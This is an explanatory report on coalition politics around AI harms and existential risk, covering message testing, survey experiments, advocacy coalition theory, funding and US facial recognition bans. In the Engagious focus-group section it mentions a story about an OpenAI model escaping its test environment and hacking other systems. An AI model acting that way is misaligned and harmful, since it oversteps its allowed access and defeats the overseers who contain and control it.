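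FrameWorks also recommends saying that AI is not conscious or aware as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, people who had said that AI might "take over" seemed reassured by this. FrameWorks considers this progress because, it argues, people can concentrate on what they can control once existential fears are "pushed to the background". Existential-risk groups would object that a system could pursue the wrong goals very capably without being conscious, so the message calms people without answering the groups' argument. The evidence for the reassurance is also more limited than for the other effects, because it comes from interviews with about 100 people and focus groups with 36.

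In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute turned its findings into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, which aims to align messages on AI across education, health, housing, labour and other fields. A coalition that followed all of the guide's advice would find it hard to include existential-risk groups.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of existential-risk groups have long complained, conversely, that talk of extinction draws attention from existing harms. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The editorial became a standard statement of this view, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes it. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, has called existential risk a diversion promoted by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

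Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such articles and interviews into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate debate about policy while they argue for self-regulation. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
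2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute them. They ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also think money for AI could support work on both present and future dangers. Executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists.

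Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the argument failing. The argument also doesn't depend on the claim about investment. A critic could drop that claim and say only that companies find it convenient to discuss a distant catastrophe when asked about biased hiring software. Companies can do this whether or not campaigners sincerely fear the catastrophe.

The second premise also depends on an unstated assumption that attention is limited, so more attention to one danger leaves less for another. This could be true of the public or of policymakers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it on the public.

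Researchers ran three online experiments in 2024, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States in February, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain in May, and the third had 4,800 in the United States in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

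The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
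| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

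The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, though when the question used a 10-point scale, the increase was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. People did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. Only the May result for impact supports the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, every group, including the people who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought immediate harms were more likely.

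This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. People on the existential-risk side have drawn a bigger conclusion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study to show that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

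### What a survey experiment cannot measure

On a rating scale, people can raise their score for extinction without lowering their score for biased software. But a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings, a foundation has a budget, and a newspaper has one front page. Schattschneider's warning that a large conflict can push a smaller one aside applies to these institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Their participants also read five headlines once, while legislators and editors have heard warnings about extinction for years.

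To find out whether attention to extinction crowds out other dangers, a researcher would have to count hearings, bills, grants and articles on each danger over time, then estimate what the counts would have been without the open letters of 2023. That estimate is difficult because ChatGPT's release, a few months before the letters, increased attention to AI in general. If a newspaper ran 10 articles on AI in 2021, 8 of them about bias, and 100 in 2023, 30 of them about bias, its coverage of bias would have nearly quadrupled while bias's share of AI coverage fell by more than half. The same counts could then be cited for or against crowding out.

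Schiff's data weakly suggest that frames can become more common at the same time. The share of Congress's tweets that mentioned competition rose from about zero to a quarter over the same three years that mentions of ethics rose. But both were new subjects in a field that Congress had barely begun to discuss, and the data stop more than three years before extinction became a common topic in Washington. Neither study shows whether hearings on superintelligence displace hearings on hiring software.

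### From worry to action

Worry about AI is widespread. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that American opinion of AI has turned starkly negative over the past year. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults by King's College London and Responsible AI UK, 42 percent said they deliberately limit how much they use AI.

Few people act on that worry. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In it, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, so people can sincerely fear AI and still vote on other issues.

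Warnings of extinction are especially hard to turn into action, and Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and may reject a message that contains one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. They also engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a takeover by machines. The psychological research behind these reasons comes from other fields, such as advertising and cancer care, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly on messages about AI.

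Nuclear war is an apparent counterexample, because it also threatened everyone yet produced a mass movement. One explanation is that campaigners in the 1950s and 1960s could appeal to people who remembered bombed cities. Benford and Snow's findings on the disarmament movement suggest a further obstacle, since activists who dwelt on the horror of nuclear war came to doubt that they could prevent it.

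Familiar dangers can fail to mobilise people too. Jobs did best in the message test, but focus group participants rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Benford and Snow would call this a failure of diagnosis, because people who blame themselves for losing work to a machine have no reason to petition anyone. Unions may have an advantage here because they already have a procedure for turning a member's individual problem into a demand on an employer.

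Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships and use the public pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and international summits, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about a teenager's suicide and a chatbot, though they admit that search data are volatile. A law written after such a death could require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which existential-risk groups also want. But legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about the most capable models.

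*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, offers some support for such a sequence. In July and August 2026, the firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to record their reactions to messages. One story worked with all four groups. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. The story includes each camp's concerns. But focus groups are small, and approval of the whole story doesn't show which part people would want in a law if a legislature had time for only one.

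## How alliances form and why they break

Campaigners can fit several dangers into one message, as the story in the Engagious focus groups did. Agreeing on a bill is harder because a bill must set specific requirements, and groups that liked the message may object to some of them. Political scientists have studied how people with similar policy views stay allied for decades, and sociologists have studied how separate protest groups come to work together.

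### Which beliefs people will trade

The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s. Sabatier's 1988 article, *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, proposed studying policy over periods of a decade or more. Its subject is the "policy subsystem", everyone who tries to influence a particular topic in a particular place. For facial recognition in one American city, that would include council members, police chiefs, suppliers, campaigners, journalists and academics.

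An advocacy coalition is a set of these people who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years. It can include officials and researchers, so it is broader than an alliance of campaign groups. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe three levels of belief:

1. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much weight liberty deserves against security.
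2. Policy core beliefs apply to one subject, such as whether the police should ever identify people in a crowd by their faces.
3. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as how long the police may keep the images.

Shared policy core beliefs define a coalition. Shared deep values help, but a socialist and a libertarian could both oppose police face recognition and work together for years. Sabatier expected people to give up secondary beliefs first. A coalition against face recognition might accept police storing images for 30 days instead of seven, but it would be very reluctant to concede that scanning crowds is acceptable.

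Each member of a coalition would save time by leaving the work to the others. The Advocacy Coalition Framework gives three reasons why people cooperate anyway. Similar beliefs make agreement easier. Members can also limit the work by coordinating loosely, for example by exchanging information, instead of writing and carrying out a plan together. And in a bitter conflict, people exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which Sabatier called the "devil shift", so doing nothing seems more dangerous than it is.

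Sabatier also expected leaders of cause-based groups to have less freedom to compromise than leaders of groups that serve their members' material interests. A union leader can defend a modest bill by pointing to the notice period it gives members, while a privacy or existential-risk group has less to show donors who gave money for a principle.

The framework includes four paths to major policy change. One is a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an election. Another is a shock inside it, such as a wrongful arrest caused by the city's own software. A third is learning, when experience or evidence changes what people believe. The last is a negotiated agreement, which is most likely when both sides find the present situation unbearable and have no other venue to try. None of these guarantees change, because some coalition still has to use the opportunity.

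Opponents are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict between them is moderate, they meet in a respected professional forum, and the question has data that both sides accept. This helps explain why some AI disputes are easier to resolve than others. Researchers can measure how often facial recognition software misidentifies Black and white faces, and a police chief may accept the result, but nobody has comparable data on the chance that a future system will escape human control.

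Evidence for the framework is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some studies found stable coalitions and others found members defecting. Learning within a coalition tends to reinforce what its members already believe, while studies of learning between coalitions have produced conflicting results.

### What brings separate groups together

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the sociological research and identifies five factors that influence coalitions: social ties, suitable organisational structures, compatible beliefs, the political environment (including threats) and resources. Social ties include brokers, people whom two camps trust and who bring them together.

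A shared threat can unite groups whose differences would otherwise keep them apart. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women were divided along class lines until opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. Similarly, unions facing hostile employers get more help from other unions, politicians and religious groups.

Brokers affect which groups join an alliance. Past collaborations and the contacts of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, an American alliance against the invasion of Iraq. By contrast, when day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations never joined them because they were busy with other issues and nobody inside them made the workers' case.

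Shared beliefs matter too, though perhaps less than scholars once thought. In the late 19th century, American farmers, temperance activists and consumers all campaigned for clean food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance activists thought impure food led to drinking, and the consumers' league spoke of women's duty to protect the household. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu concluded that these different reasons helped broaden the coalition. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile this with research that stresses shared ideology by arguing that groups that cooperate loosely need less agreement than groups that meet every week.

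Poor groups have reason to pool what they have, but coalitions are more common when resources are plentiful, because meetings take staff time. Groups with a clear division of labour also find it easier to cooperate, since they can send somebody to the meetings. Governments can keep groups apart. One study in the review suggests that separate US policy systems for labour and the environment discouraged unions and environmentalists from working together. Similarly, a union that lobbies a labour committee might seldom meet an existential-risk group that lobbies a technology committee.

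### The price of a letter, a campaign and an organisation

Alliances differ in how long they last and how formal they are. The table sets out what each kind asks of its members.

| Kind of alliance | What members do | What it costs them | How much they must agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off joint letter | Sign one text | A few hours, and some risk to their reputation | The text | The Pro-Human AI Declaration |
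| Campaign alliance | Lobby or protest together for months or years | Regular meetings, shared drafts and some freedom to speak alone | The goal and the main tactics | Win Without War |
| Standing organisation | Keep a common name and staff across many issues | Money, a share of control, and positions that some supporters may dislike | A general outlook | EDRi |

A long list of signatories does not show that an alliance can run a campaign. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 US states, found that lobbying coalitions usually have ten members or fewer. The 114 organisations that signed the 2021 statement on the EU AI Act could not have negotiated each amendment together.

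Working closely with others makes people choosier about their partners. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), an American grant-maker, cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. This favours alliances between similar groups, even where a less similar partner would bring more votes.

### An illustration: should a privacy group join?

The figures in this example are invented. A privacy group wants a state law on hiring software that bans analyzing applicants' faces and limits the storage of their data. It values that law at 100. Campaigning alone, it has a 10 percent chance of success, so the attempt is worth 10.

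Suppose several unions and consumer groups invite a privacy group into a campaign alliance. Together they would have a 30 percent chance of passing a law, but only if the privacy group drops the ban it wants in it. The group values the law without the ban at 60, so the campaign is worth 18 to it. Joining would take staff time worth 3, and some donors who dislike the new partners would leave, a loss of 4, so the net value of joining is 11.

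| Choice | Chance of a law | Value of that law | Costs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign alone | 10% | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Join the alliance | 30% | 60 | 7 | 11 |
| Stay out while the others continue | 25% | 60 | 0 | 15 |

Joining is slightly better than campaigning alone. If the loss from offended donors were 6 instead of 4, the result of joining would fall to 9 and the group would do better alone.

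As the last row shows, if the others would carry on without the privacy group and still have a 25 percent chance of success, the group gains most by letting them do the work. It should join only if the alliance would otherwise collapse, or if its membership would raise the chance of success by much more than five points. Every other member can make the same calculation, so an alliance that all of them want may never form.

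Research on real lobbying partly fits this picture. *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997) found that a group probably loses more than it gains by joining when its interest in the issue is narrow and its possible allies have little to offer. The benefits seem substantial when organisations thought to be pivotal have joined or when the opposition is strong. In the example, a pivotal member would raise the 30 percent, and a strong opponent would lower the 10 percent.

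### Why small demands hold and large ones split

A second invented example shows how a bill's content affects the alliance behind it. Four groups rate three bills by how much they would gain or lose from each.

| Bill | Union | Privacy group | Civil rights group | Existential-risk group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Companies must tell people when AI makes a decision about them | +2 | +3 | +3 | +1 | 9 |
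| B. Bill A, plus outside audits using data on race and disability | +4 | −1 | +9 | +2 | 14 |
| C. Bill A, plus a halt to training larger models | −3 | +3 | +2 | +11 | 13 |

All four groups gain from bill A. Bills B and C would bring them more in total, but each would make one group worse off and give it a reason to leave the coalition. The privacy group would oppose B because the auditors would hold sensitive data, and the union would oppose C because some of its members build data centres.

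Bill B is fairly easy to repair. If auditors had to delete the data after each test, the privacy group's rating might rise to +2, and all four groups would gain. In Sabatier's framework this would count as a trade over secondary beliefs, because no group has given up a basic position. Bill C can't be repaired this way, because the existential-risk group sees the halt as the purpose of the bill, and a halt with enough exceptions to satisfy the union might not prevent the danger.

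Small demands have a weakness too, because they can attract many signatures but very little work. The existential-risk group gains only 1 from bill A, which might not justify the time it spends in meetings. A small demand such as "humans in charge" might also postpone a quarrel until a legislator asks what the words mean.

### How alliances end

A coalition that depends on a threat can dissolve when the threat goes away. The American movement against the Iraq war shrank after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its supporters had seen Republican leaders as the problem.

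Partners can also fall out without either changing its mind. Feminists for Life, an American group that opposes abortion, worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence in the early 1970s. After the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling, abortion became central to feminist politics, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners. Unions and existential-risk groups could face the same problem if they cooperated on chatbots and a halt to AI development then became the main issue in Congress.

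The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years before a shortage of money ended it. Unions had provided its support staff and means of communication, and when they provided less, ideological differences and poor communication also contributed to its end.

A rich partner also brings risks. The Ogoni, an indigenous people in the Niger Delta, wanted recognition of their rights and autonomy. To win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they put more stress on pollution and economic exploitation. The outside groups helped, but the Ogoni's main demand suffered.

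Researchers know less about whether coalitions are worth these costs than about how they form. In comparisons of Latin American campaigns against privatisation and austerity, broader coalitions did better, but Van Dyke and Amos describe research on coalition success as limited. Broad coalitions may also form more easily around causes that were already popular, which would make them look more effective than they are.

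### Do non-business groups want the same rules?

The European Commission held a public consultation on AI in 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act. Organisations based in the EU sent 505 responses, about 40 percent of them from companies and business associations. The questionnaire asked respondents to rate six worries about AI, such as discrimination and risks to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). A little over 400 of the organisations answered these questions.

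| Type of organisation | Average worry about AI | Average support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses that responded to the consultation were less worried about AI than other respondents and wanted looser rules. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities. PICUM, a Brussels organisation that defends undocumented migrants, was worried about AI in policing and immigration control. The gap between businesses and other respondents was widest in countries with a strong commercial AI industry.

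In Sabatier's framework, the non-business organisations seem to share a policy core belief that government should impose binding rules on AI. But a coalition must also coordinate, and the scores don't show whether these organisations ever spoke to each other. The questions also made agreement easier, because all six requirements were closer to bill A than to bill C and none was a halt to AI development. Most non-business answers were so close to the maximum of 5 that the scale could show little difference among them. The averages for "others" combine unions with government bodies, so they can't show what unions wanted.

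In the consultation, even businesses rated the requirements above 4. The conflict was over how strict the rules should be, and a company could agree that human oversight is important while expecting to regulate itself.

### Comments on biometrics in Washington

Coordination is easier to look for in the comments on biometric technology that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested from October 2021 to January 2022, while preparing its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) analysed all 130 comments, totalling 1,099 pages, in *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*.

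Nonprofit interest groups sent 44 comments, academics 29, private companies 27, trade associations 13, private citizens 13, and state and local government bodies four. Nearly two-thirds of the comments discussed facial recognition. The researchers sorted all 130 by policy preference. In 90 of them, or 69 percent, the commenters wanted a stronger central role for government. In the other 40, they preferred arrangements such as industry codes and market pressure.

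These look like the beginnings of two advocacy coalitions, yet organisations wrote only one comment jointly, which came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the subsystem was "nascent": the subject was new, nobody was sure which institution should decide, and stable coalitions had yet to appear. Nine of the 44 nonprofit groups were less than about ten years old.

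The lack of joint comments is only limited evidence that groups did not coordinate. The White House capped each comment at ten pages, so three groups that wrote separately had 30 pages between them. Separate comments also make support look wider. Campaigners could have agreed on their arguments by telephone beforehand, which would count as weak coordination under the framework but would not appear in the public record. The 69 percent is also a broad category that includes both groups that wanted outright bans and groups that wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

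Participation has since grown considerably. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in early 2025, it received 10,068, including 9,313 from individual citizens and 193 from nonprofit groups. That request covered all of AI, so its total is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but a potential broker now has many more people to bring together.

### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

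An alliance between rights groups and existential-risk groups would need people both sides trust. Researchers are likely candidates, since campaigners cite their work and advocacy coalitions can include them. Two papers have measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labeled a paper "pure" safety if it had only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They labeled authors the same way.

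Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 people, 83.1 percent of the links joined authors from the same group, safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller then looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. They repeatedly shuffled the group labels among the authors to find out what chance would produce.

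| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics authors who can reach each other in five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that a few brokers connect the two fields. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of links within the same group rose to 85.8 percent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 percent. But the shuffled network depends almost as heavily on a small elite, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The difference in reach, 16.9 against 21.5 percent, is better evidence of a gap between the fields.

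The two camps also overlap more than one would guess from the headline figure. In the network, 51 percent of authors had a mixed label because their papers contained at least one keyword from each side. This is a loose criterion, since a safety paper that mentions fairness once could meet it. Still, it is hard to describe a field as split in two when about half of its regular authors use both vocabularies.

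In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's ideas. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, which they extended with work from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used the scores to sort the papers into four modes they had defined.

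| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4 percent of the total. Only 163 papers fell into the other three modes, and 32 of those were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. Sixty percent of the safety papers never referred to ethics research, and 75 percent of the ethics papers never referred to safety research.

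Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only whether a paper discusses them. A mathematician who writes about network robustness without mentioning discrimination has not refused to discuss anything. The 95.4 percent figure therefore measures specialisation more than hostility. It would be more informative alongside a similar figure for two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

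The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is partly due to the model's influence on their scores.

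Their close reading of the 163 papers is more useful to a broker. Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics doubt that tests of AI systems measure what developers think they measure, which could support a joint demand for independent audits. Outright disagreement was rare, with only 1.36 percent of the positions the papers took on a risk or remedy rejecting it. But among the papers that seriously combine the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, such as auditing and incident reporting, while only one of the 21 from ethics did. Ethics researchers have written a great deal about audits, but seldom in papers that also deal with safety.

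Neither study measures ties between campaigners. A union official and an existential-risk lobbyist can meet at a legislator's office without either having written a paper. Co-authorship also requires close cooperation, more like a campaign alliance than a joint letter, so a lack of it does not rule out looser alliances.

### Who pays each camp

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide on separate conferences, academic departments and funding, but they collected no data on funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main cause of open confrontation, though they leave the question open. Funding is a plausible cause, but neither paper tests it.

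Existential-risk groups and rights groups have largely different donors. Existential-risk groups have relied heavily on donors close to effective altruism. The most important is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has funded the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and has financed much safety research. Rights groups depend more on foundations with a longer record of supporting civil liberties and social justice. The Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations helped launch the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the European AI & Society Fund combines money from several foundations to support groups such as EDRi.

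Separate donors can keep groups apart without intending to. A group has to show its donor progress on the problem the donor cares about, and months spent on another camp's bill may not count. Donors also pay for the fellowships and conferences where people make friends, so ties form inside each camp and few people connect the camps. In the invented example, a rights group might lose supporters by allying with an organisation financed by a technology billionaire, and it might also fear being treated as the Ogoni were by richer partners.

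Critics on the rights side argue that this money determines which dangers receive staff and attention. Timnit Gebru wrote about effective altruism's influence on AI safety in *Wired*. Some donors also have a financial interest in the industry. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in the AI company Anthropic. A rights campaigner can reasonably ask whether such donors would pay for a campaign against AI in hiring or policing.

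Existential-risk groups can reply that their donors bring new money to the field. A donor motivated by fear of extinction might otherwise have given to malaria prevention rather than to research on biased software. Some of these groups also ask for laws that would hurt their donors' investments. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have applied to Anthropic and every other leading laboratory. Rights groups also have ties to industrial wealth, since the Ford Foundation began with a car maker's fortune.

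The reply is stronger on grants than on access to lawmakers, because a new donor increases total funding but not the number of hearings. If existential-risk groups can afford more lobbyists, they may take up more of a legislator's time even though they have taken no money from other groups. Rights groups have a weaker case if they dismiss an argument because of who funds it, since a rich donor's fear of AI may still be justified.

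Donors could also make cooperation easier by paying for staff who work for both camps. The Wisconsin network of unions and environmentalists ran for ten years with shared staff paid for by one side, and did not last long after that funding ended.

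## Facial recognition bans in US cities

Coalitions opposing police facial recognition in the United States found city councils willing to act on their demands. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, but between 2019 and 2021 about 20 councils barred their own police and other departments from using the technology. Two of the campaign's victories, in New Orleans and the state of Virginia, lasted less than two years.

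### Venue shopping

Groups that lose in one institution often take the issue to another where they expect a friendlier audience. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this "venue shopping." It is part of their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which tries to explain why most policies barely change for years and a few then change very fast.

*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how excluded groups challenge what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, in which a small circle of officials and interest groups controls an issue and keeps others away by presenting it as technical, dull or already solved. Excluded groups first try to change the policy from within. If they fail, they look for another venue, such as a court, a legislative committee or a different level of government. They also try to change the policy's image, or how people understand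 it, because a new image gives other institutions a reason to step in. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of civilian nuclear power. Specialists controlled nuclear policy while people associated it with economic progress, but began to lose control when opponents tied it to danger and environmental damage.

Police use of facial recognition resembled such a monopoly. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. New York's police had used it for about eight years before any city banned it. The National League of Cities (2021), which represents US municipalities, observed that the technology had spread before communities had discussed what policy they wanted.

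Munira Mohamed of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota told Vice that the police lobby is especially powerful in state legislatures, which pushes campaigners against facial recognition towards cities. They chose a smaller arena where their opponents were weaker, whereas Schattschneider expected the losing side of a conflict to look for a larger audience. However, a city council can only bind its own departments.

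The coalitions behind the bans hoped that local laws would spread. Baumgartner and Jones describe a similar process with tobacco in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Other state attorneys general copied the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general until the industry agreed to a national settlement worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A law that cities could copy

The ACLU already had a model law that required city councils to approve any purchase of surveillance equipment by the police or another department, and 13 cities had passed a version by the summer of 2019. The facial recognition ban added five sentences to the 12-page law. The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans* reports that Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, copied the wording from San Francisco. Hofer said an ACLU lawyer, Matt Cagle, had worked on it there with a member of the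 city's Board of Supervisors. After Oakland's first vote, councillors from Ithaca, New York, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, called to ask for the text.

San Francisco was the first US city to vote for a ban, in May 2019. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*, the supervisors discussed the burden that the wider law might put on the police and the transit system, but did not debate the ban itself. Only one supervisor, a former prosecutor, voted against the law. The ban did not cover businesses, private individuals or federal agencies at the airport and port.

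Somerville, near Boston, followed in June. Oakland's council held its first vote in July. Fewer than ten people spoke on the measure, all eight council members backed it, and the sale of a city lot to a health company caused more argument. The council refused a police request to still be allowed to search recorded footage. The department said it did not use facial recognition, so the ban did not end any existing use. One speaker, an elderly Black woman, asked how a rule about technology would help her son and grandson, whom the police already profiled without it.

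National groups then made the law easier to adopt elsewhere. In July 2019 Fight for the Future (2019), a digital rights group, published a toolkit for local activists and a map of places that used or resisted the technology. The ACLU's Northern California branch wrote a model ordinance and a sample coalition letter. The letter has blanks for the date and the council's address, and comes with instructions to send it at least a week before the meeting.

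The ordinance, published as the ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition*, goes further than a ban on the software:

- City departments may not obtain, keep or use information from facial recognition either, so they can't ask another agency to run a search for them.
- A department that receives such information by accident breaks no rule if it did not ask for it and reports it to the council within seven days.
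- Anyone may sue the city to enforce the ban, and a successful plaintiff recovers legal costs.
- Courts and city bodies may not accept evidence that a department gathered in breach of the ban.

By the end of 2019, Berkeley, Alameda, Brookline and Northampton had also passed bans. The first three cities all had left-leaning councils, which made the campaign look narrower than its supporters wanted. Supporters pointed to a congressional hearing where Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, and Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican, both called the technology a threat.

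### Who joined

The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 organisations in the San Francisco coalition. Privacy groups such as EFF and Oakland Privacy are a minority. The others include the racial justice groups Color of Change and Data for Black Lives, the Asian Law Alliance, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Transgender Law Center, the National Center for Lesbian Rights and the Coalition on Homelessness. Each could describe the harm to its own members. An immigrant group, for example, could point to deportation, and the coalition's joint statement warned that face surveillance would "entangle people with ICE", the federal immigration police. The list includes no trade unions or existential-risk groups.

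The coalition supporting the bans includes both the San Francisco branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and the Tenth Amendment Center, a libertarian organisation that wants states and cities to resist federal power. The Center has its own reason for supporting bans. When Minneapolis passed one, it argued that the federal government builds its databases partly from what states and cities collect, and that "data that doesn't exist cannot be entered into federal databases" (Tenth Amendment Center, 2021). The Center later joined 33 other groups in asking New York City for a ban.

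Sabatier's framework allows for such an alliance because the two share a policy core belief. Cooperating was also easy, since a ban costs no money and requires no new agency that one of them might dislike. The Center would have found it harder to sign a demand for public auditors. Local coalitions also coordinated openly, with shared letters and a shared text, while nearly all the groups commenting on biometrics to the White House wrote separately.

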